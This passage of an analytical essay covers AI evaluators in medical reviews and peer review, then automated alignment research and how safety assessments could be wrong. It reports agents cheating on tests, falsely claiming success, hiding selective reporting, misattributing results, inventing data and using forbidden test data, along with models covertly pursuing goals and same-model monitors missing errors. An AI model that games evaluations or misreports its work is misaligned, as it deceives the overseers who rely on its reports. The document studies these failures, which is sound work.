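The categories are more useful than a general call for human oversight because a team can use them to decide what kind of checking to do. "Requires validation within the review" is the most demanding category in practice. RAISE gives performance comparable to people's as an example of adequate performance. A team with 20 relevant studies can make this comparison, but it will often be unable to tell an evaluator that is as good as a person from one that is clearly worse.

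### Cochrane's platform study

Cochrane plans to gather stronger evidence through CESAR, a trial of AI tools in real review updates. Its design comes from the platform trials that tested COVID-19 treatments. All the AI tools share one comparison group, and the researchers can add or drop tools without restarting the trial. Gartlehner argues in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative* that this flexibility is necessary because the results of a conventional test may be out of date before anyone uses them.

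Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and kept five more in reserve. The researchers will randomly assign the tools to reviews and run each fully automated task ten times in a single day to see how much the results vary. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal relationship with either tool.

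CESAR will also trace errors through to the meta-analyses and certainty ratings. Gartlehner calls it the first study that aims to quantify these effects. Earlier researchers simulated the loss of studies from finished reviews, but CESAR should show the effects of mistakes AI tools actually make during a review.

An abstract-screening tool is dropped from the study if its measured sensitivity is below 80% or the upper end of its confidence interval is below 95%. These limits are lenient when there is little data. A tool that found 17 of 20 relevant studies would stay, because its interval runs from 62% to 97%. A tool that found 170 of 200 has the same measured sensitivity but would be dropped, because its interval ends at about 90%. The rules are a sensible way to remove clearly inadequate tools, but staying in the study doesn't show that a tool's sensitivity has reached 95%. To show that,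 the lower end of the interval would have to be above 95%.

For data extraction, the limits include a sensitivity of at least 90% and major errors in no more than 3% of cases. A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected. Counting major errors separately is clearly better than using a single accuracy figure, in which a rounding error and a reversed result count equally.

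In September 2026, Cochrane expected findings later that year, but does not seem to have published any by early December. The first results will come from a descriptive analysis of 10 to 15 reviews, so they are unlikely to establish how well AI screens in general. They may be more informative about how much time the tools save and which kinds of mistakes affect a review's conclusions.

### Conditions for use and limits on authority

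For peer review, Baumann and colleagues propose conditions that an AI system should meet before it influences decisions:

- It must preserve the diversity of reviewers' views.
- It must resist attempts to raise scores without improving the research.
- It must have an acceptably low rate of false positives.
- The organisers must disclose the model version, the prompts and how they use the output.

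They consider diversity and resistance to gaming necessary but not sufficient, because a conference would still have to decide who is accountable for mistakes. They also cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

An institution can test most of these conditions, but it needs to choose its measures carefully. The important measure is whether evaluators make different mistakes while still recognising good work, which requires some trustworthy answers to compare their judgements against. Diversity alone is a poor measure, because an evaluator that assigned scores at random would produce very diverse reviews.

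The acceptable rate of false positives depends on how common real errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a tool flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound papers. It flags 40 papers correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 70% of the flagged papers are sound. A conference that rejected papers based on these flags would do more harm than good. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates of up to 35% for current error-detection systems.

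Wang and colleagues assume that no test will make judgements of novelty or significance reliable. They therefore propose limiting the influence of any single judgement, human or AI, rather than asking whether an evaluator is good enough. Whoever writes a criticism should not also turn it into a score. Someone else should check whether the criticism is supported by the evidence and serious enough to affect the decision. Authors should be able to challenge the criticism, and the record should show when an unsupported one influenced the outcome.

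In one version of the scheme, an AI system writes a critique without a score, and people decide whether they agree with it. Separately, human reviewers write critiques, and an AI system gives each one the score that best fits its text. A chair then reads both sets of judgements and decides.

Wang and colleagues tried this on one borderline paper with four human supervisors, an experienced area chair and ChatGPT-5.1. All four supervisors found checking the AI critique easier than writing an ordinary review, but only two chose to consult the paper. A person who reads only the critique can judge whether it is coherent, but not whether it is true or what it leaves out. One paper is also too few to show whether the scheme improves decisions.

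The two proposals protect against different failures. Testing keeps a bad evaluator from being used, but even a thorough test can miss a weakness, and an update can introduce a new one. Limits on authority reduce the damage in those cases, but they don't make the judgements more accurate, and they provide little protection if the second judge shares the first one's errors, as two similar LLMs often do.

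Limits on an AI evaluator's authority are also hard to apply when it works as a filter, because a person would have to look at every item it rejected. A funder can do that for 76 grant proposals a year, but with 8,915 search results, the checking would take up most of the time the evaluator saves the review team.

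## What this means for automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems more capable than people. Developers have begun to give some of this research to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. As agents do more of the research, people's work will shift towards judging the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) compares this role to that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. The agents' research would help developers decide whether an AI model is safe to use, so a wrong judgement about that research could do far more damage than a badly spent grant.

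### How a convincing assessment could be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a chain of models. Developers start with an agent they have good reason to trust. That agent and human researchers study the next, slightly more capable model and write an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is not covertly pursuing goals of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the model, and it helps assess its successor. At first, people choose the questions and weigh the evidence, while agents write code and run experiments. Later, the agents also propose research directions, invent the measures of success and draft the assessments.

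The argument, published in May 2026, assumes that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the research. It has four premises:

1. A safety assessment depends on judgements that have no clear test.
2. People make systematic errors in these judgements, and agents trained on human feedback will learn them.
3. Training rewards research that people approve of, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
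4. The pieces of evidence share errors, so together they are weaker than they look.

If all four are true, an assessment can pass careful review and still be badly wrong. Developers might then deploy a dangerous model because they believe it is safe.

### Judgements with no clear test

It is unsafe to give a very capable model the opportunity to do serious harm just to see whether it would. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply for the new model. This evidence is less direct than evidence of programming ability, which a developer can get by running the programs a model writes.

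Even a seemingly simple measurement can depend on judgement. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half of the time, based on how long the tasks take people. The model cheated on some tasks. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three a sound measurement. Experts can also disagree about how to interpret good evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

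Researchers already have tests for many alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten of these failures. Good tests make a large part of alignment research checkable, but someone still has to decide whether the tests cover the failures that matter and whether a model that passes them will behave the same way in use.

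### Errors in human judgement

Scientists have sometimes agreed on a wrong answer for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. An agent that learns from people's verdicts will learn their mistakes too, and the same people are unlikely to notice those mistakes when they review its work.

Human alignment researchers also have these blind spots, so they are a reason to distrust alignment research in general. They count against automation only if agents' errors are worse or harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents also produce more research than people have time to check, and they may eventually use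 arguments that people can't follow.

These reasons are plausible, but they are mostly predictions. No experiment seems to have compared how many errors survive review in human and AI alignment research. AI reviewers of papers have found errors that human reviewers missed, so agents may also correct for some human blind spots.

### Research that people approve of

The third premise is that the errors left after training are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 50. Training on the reviewers' verdicts removes 45 of the noticeable errors but only 5 of the others. The research now has half as many errors, but reviewers miss 90% of them. Before training, a reviewer who found 50 errors could guess that about as many remained. After training, the reviewer finds 5 and may conclude that the work is nearly flawless, although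 45 remain.

In this example, training has made the number of visible errors a bad guide to the number of hidden ones, without adding any hidden errors. Bowkis and colleagues think continued training could also make errors harder to spot, as happens when authors tailor papers to an AI evaluator. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but they get far less feedback than a model does in training.

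Developers could avoid the problem by rewarding agents for being right instead of for winning approval. An agent could learn to predict the results of honesty tests that researchers have already run. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this training depends on the quality of the tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad measurements, and nobody will be able to tell from its score.

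Current models sometimes misreport their work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts, according to developers' reports cited by Bowkis and colleagues. These false reports were easy to catch because the testers knew no honest solution existed. They are evidence that agents overstate their results, but not that reviewers would fail to notice.

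### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment might cite ten studies that all reach the same conclusion. Suppose developers start by giving a model a 50% chance of being safe, and each study reports a result that is twice as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Suppose also that all the studies may rely on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the studies would report the same results for an unsafe model as for a safe one. The table shows the probability that the model is unsafe after different numbers of favourable studies.

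| Favourable studies | If the studies are independent | If all rely on the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 9% |

With ten studies, an assessor who overlooks the shared assumption underestimates the danger by a factor of more than 90, even if every study reported its own results correctly. Adding more studies of the same kind hardly helps, just as adding similar AI judges to a panel soon stops making it more reliable.

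Human researchers share assumptions too. Developers can use agents from several companies, but models from different companies also share many errors, and a new assumption may go unnoticed in all of the agents' work. Developers could instead base the assessment on a few key studies, whose assumptions are easier to examine. They would then depend on the judgement of whoever chose the studies, possibly an agent.

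Another proposal is debate, in which two AI agents argue about a claim until a person can settle it by judging one decisive point. This suits a claim that follows logically from others. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate work for a safety assessment, which has to combine many uncertain findings that depend on one another. They suggest that the diagrams safety engineers already draw of such dependencies may help, although these diagrams can include only the dependencies that someone has noticed.

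### Automated research on ten measurable failures

The best evidence for automation comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model to misbehave less. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five tests. It repeated this for up to 48 hours and could read the other agents' results. The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

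The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that test kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all cases reduced the failure in longer simulated conversations. These results make it unlikely that the agents merely found tricks for raising particular scores. But when agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other situations, so the variety of tests matters.

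For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. Each agent cost about $4 per hour, and each person cost $150 per hour.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. First, people submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Second, only the agents could change a method that scored zero, and the scoring made zeros easy to get. It used the geometric mean, so a method that closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests but did nothing on a third scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored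 above zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison, and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released version. This resembles the plan, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of simulated conversation to choose its method, so the 65% is less independent than the results on the smaller models.

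The experiment does little to weaken the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that tests could measure. But it does weaken any general claim that automated alignment research can't be trusted. Agents can do useful work on known failures if people choose and check the tests. When a failure is unknown or too rare to have a test, the agents have no way to measure progress on it, and a model could improve on all ten failures while developing another.

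### Two projects without a score to raise

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data it isn't suited to. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each project. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference.

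The authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and the engineering, which the agents completed almost without help, but the research itself was poor. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as substantial findings. On the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful ones existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called "a huge leap".

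An agent could make the same mistake in a safety assessment. If a model passes a few tests for deception, the agent may conclude that the model isn't deceptive, when the tests were just too weak to detect deception. Nguyen noticed the earlier mistake after working on the same question for months. People who review a lot of AI-written alignment research will rarely know each question that well.

The agents do not seem to have tried to deceive anyone. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant hiding or misrepresentation of results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the data didn't support them. This counts against the idea that agents already produce polished research with errors too subtle for experts to notice. But the study covers only two projects, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one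 of the projects had nearly all the same problems.

### Results that look better than the work

Other agents have overstated their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. It reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

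*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their write-ups mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, which made the results look better than they were. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Luck alone can produce such an improvement. If a method has no effect and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will typically be about 1.9 points above the average.

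Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own study, also from October, examined 135 papers that nine agents had written about 15 open research problems. An LLM judge passed only 21 of the papers in an integrity check. People then traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but the agent had taken them from the wrong experiment, measure or run. AI systems make a similar mistake in medical reviews when they report deaths in hospital as deaths within 90 days.

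Searching the files for a number is therefore a poor check. It would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right source. People agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable. An LLM given the same evidence confirmed more of the genuine claims than the program did, but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. For a safety assessment, the stricter program is probably preferable, provided that people check the claims it can't certify rather than treat them as false.

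### AI systems that review AI research

People can't check all automated alignment research by hand, so developers will be tempted to have AI systems review it. Some systems already review their own papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and then peer-reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of human review for a conference workshop.

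Approval from an AI reviewer can be very weak evidence of a paper's quality. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and LLM reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that other AI reviewers had criticised heavily, and the agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a 2026 study that used the same tool, concludes that the tool cannot be trusted on its own.

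Using the same model as researcher and reviewer adds the risk that both overlook the same errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents and the monitor that approved their code both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The same model also made the final decision on suspected cheating, which it confirmed in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. The true rate may be higher, because the count excludes any cheating the model didn't recognise.

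Using another company's model as the reviewer is safer, but the verdict may depend heavily on which model a developer chooses. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues repeated the integrity check on 30 papers with a second company's model, it passed twice as many as the first model had. A developer who wanted a favourable verdict could choose the more lenient model.

Giving the reviewer better evidence may help more than changing the model. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested two research systems for four faults, such as choosing easy test datasets or reporting only good results. Both systems sometimes invented data or used only part of the data they were given, without saying so in the paper. Both also chose which experiments to report partly based on the final test scores, which inflates the results.

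In this study's audit, mentioned earlier, an LLM was right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the records of the work. Half of the examples had faults, so the first figure is little better than chance. The manuscript left out most of the decisions that had caused the faults, so even an excellent reader could not have found them there.

An audit with 81.5% accuracy still gets nearly one example in five wrong, and the faults were of types the researchers already knew about. The records are also often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that code had been released for 83% of 24 research systems, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. An AI company can keep complete records of its own agents, but outside assessors see only what the company shows them, and readers may see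 less. In METR's published assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

### Audit agents that assist experts

An AI system can also help people examine the records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, November 2026) reported a small trial of audit agents, which answer questions about a research project by searching its code and records. The researchers inserted errors into an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations, and eight people had an hour to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the full records and an audit agent.

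The people with an audit agent found an average of 3.50 inserted errors, compared with 0.25 for the others. The difference is large, but each group had only four people, so one unusually good reviewer could account for a fair part of it. The trial also can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the records, because one group had both and the other had neither. Of the 33 problems that the assisted group reported, 19 did not match an inserted error. Some of these may have been real mistakes already in the work, and others false alarms.

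How well the records are organised seems to matter too. In a separate test, AI auditors looked for 25 falsified claims among 50. The best auditor's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.97 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.27 with the report alone. Auditors did worse with the records of two other research systems, where the relevant evidence was sometimes scattered across several files.

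Audit agents also found a real problem. The research system had downloaded test data it had been told not to use. The researchers went back to a version from before the download, blocked access to the data and repeated the later work.

This is good evidence for using audit agents to check whether a paper describes the work accurately. The inserted errors all contradicted something in the code or the records, so a careful search could settle each case. A safety assessment can agree with every record and still be wrong, because the experiments don't reveal how a more capable model will behave. No study seems to have tested whether audit agents help people judge such assessments.

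### How far the comparison with medicine and peer review goes

Misplaced numbers, unreported selection and shared errors can distort a safety assessment as they can a systematic review, and the methods for finding these problems should work for both. Experience from peer review is also relevant because alignment researchers publish at many of the same conferences.

When an AI evaluator screens studies or proposals, a cautious team sets a lenient threshold because the main danger is rejecting something good. Safety assessment requires a strict threshold because the main danger is approving something bad, although strictness causes delay and may mean losing a useful model. A tool that suits screening because it keeps almost everything would therefore be terrible at assessing safety.

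Medicine also has better ways to discover its mistakes than alignment research does. Researchers can test the same drug in several trials, and doctors can see what happens to patients after a guideline recommends it. A wrong recommendation may harm many people, but later evidence can lead doctors to stop using the drug. In alignment research, by contrast, each new AI model differs from the last, so a good record with earlier models is only partial evidence about a more capable one. Peer review has weaker feedback than medicine, but other researchers can still test a paper's claims after a conference wrongly accepts it.

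Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on correcting mistakes later, because the first clear sign of one may be a catastrophe. Automating the research also requires a series of correct assessments. If each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row are right is about 77%. The real chance may be lower, because a model that wrongly passes one assessment then helps to write the next.

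This argument is strong for a model that could prevent people from correcting it, but it doesn't apply to every model. Developers can withdraw a model that misbehaves visibly, limit what it may do at first and increase capability in small steps. Bowkis and colleagues themselves note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Researchers can learn from mistakes about these models which tests to distrust. It is uncertain how long they will be able to learn this way, and deciding when they no longer can is a judgement with no clear test.

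Alignment researchers have some advantages over doctors. They can copy a model, run it thousands of times under slightly different conditions and examine its internal workings. They can also test the reviewing process before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the right answers are known. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Developers could run both tests now, while the models under study are still too weak for a missed error to do harm.
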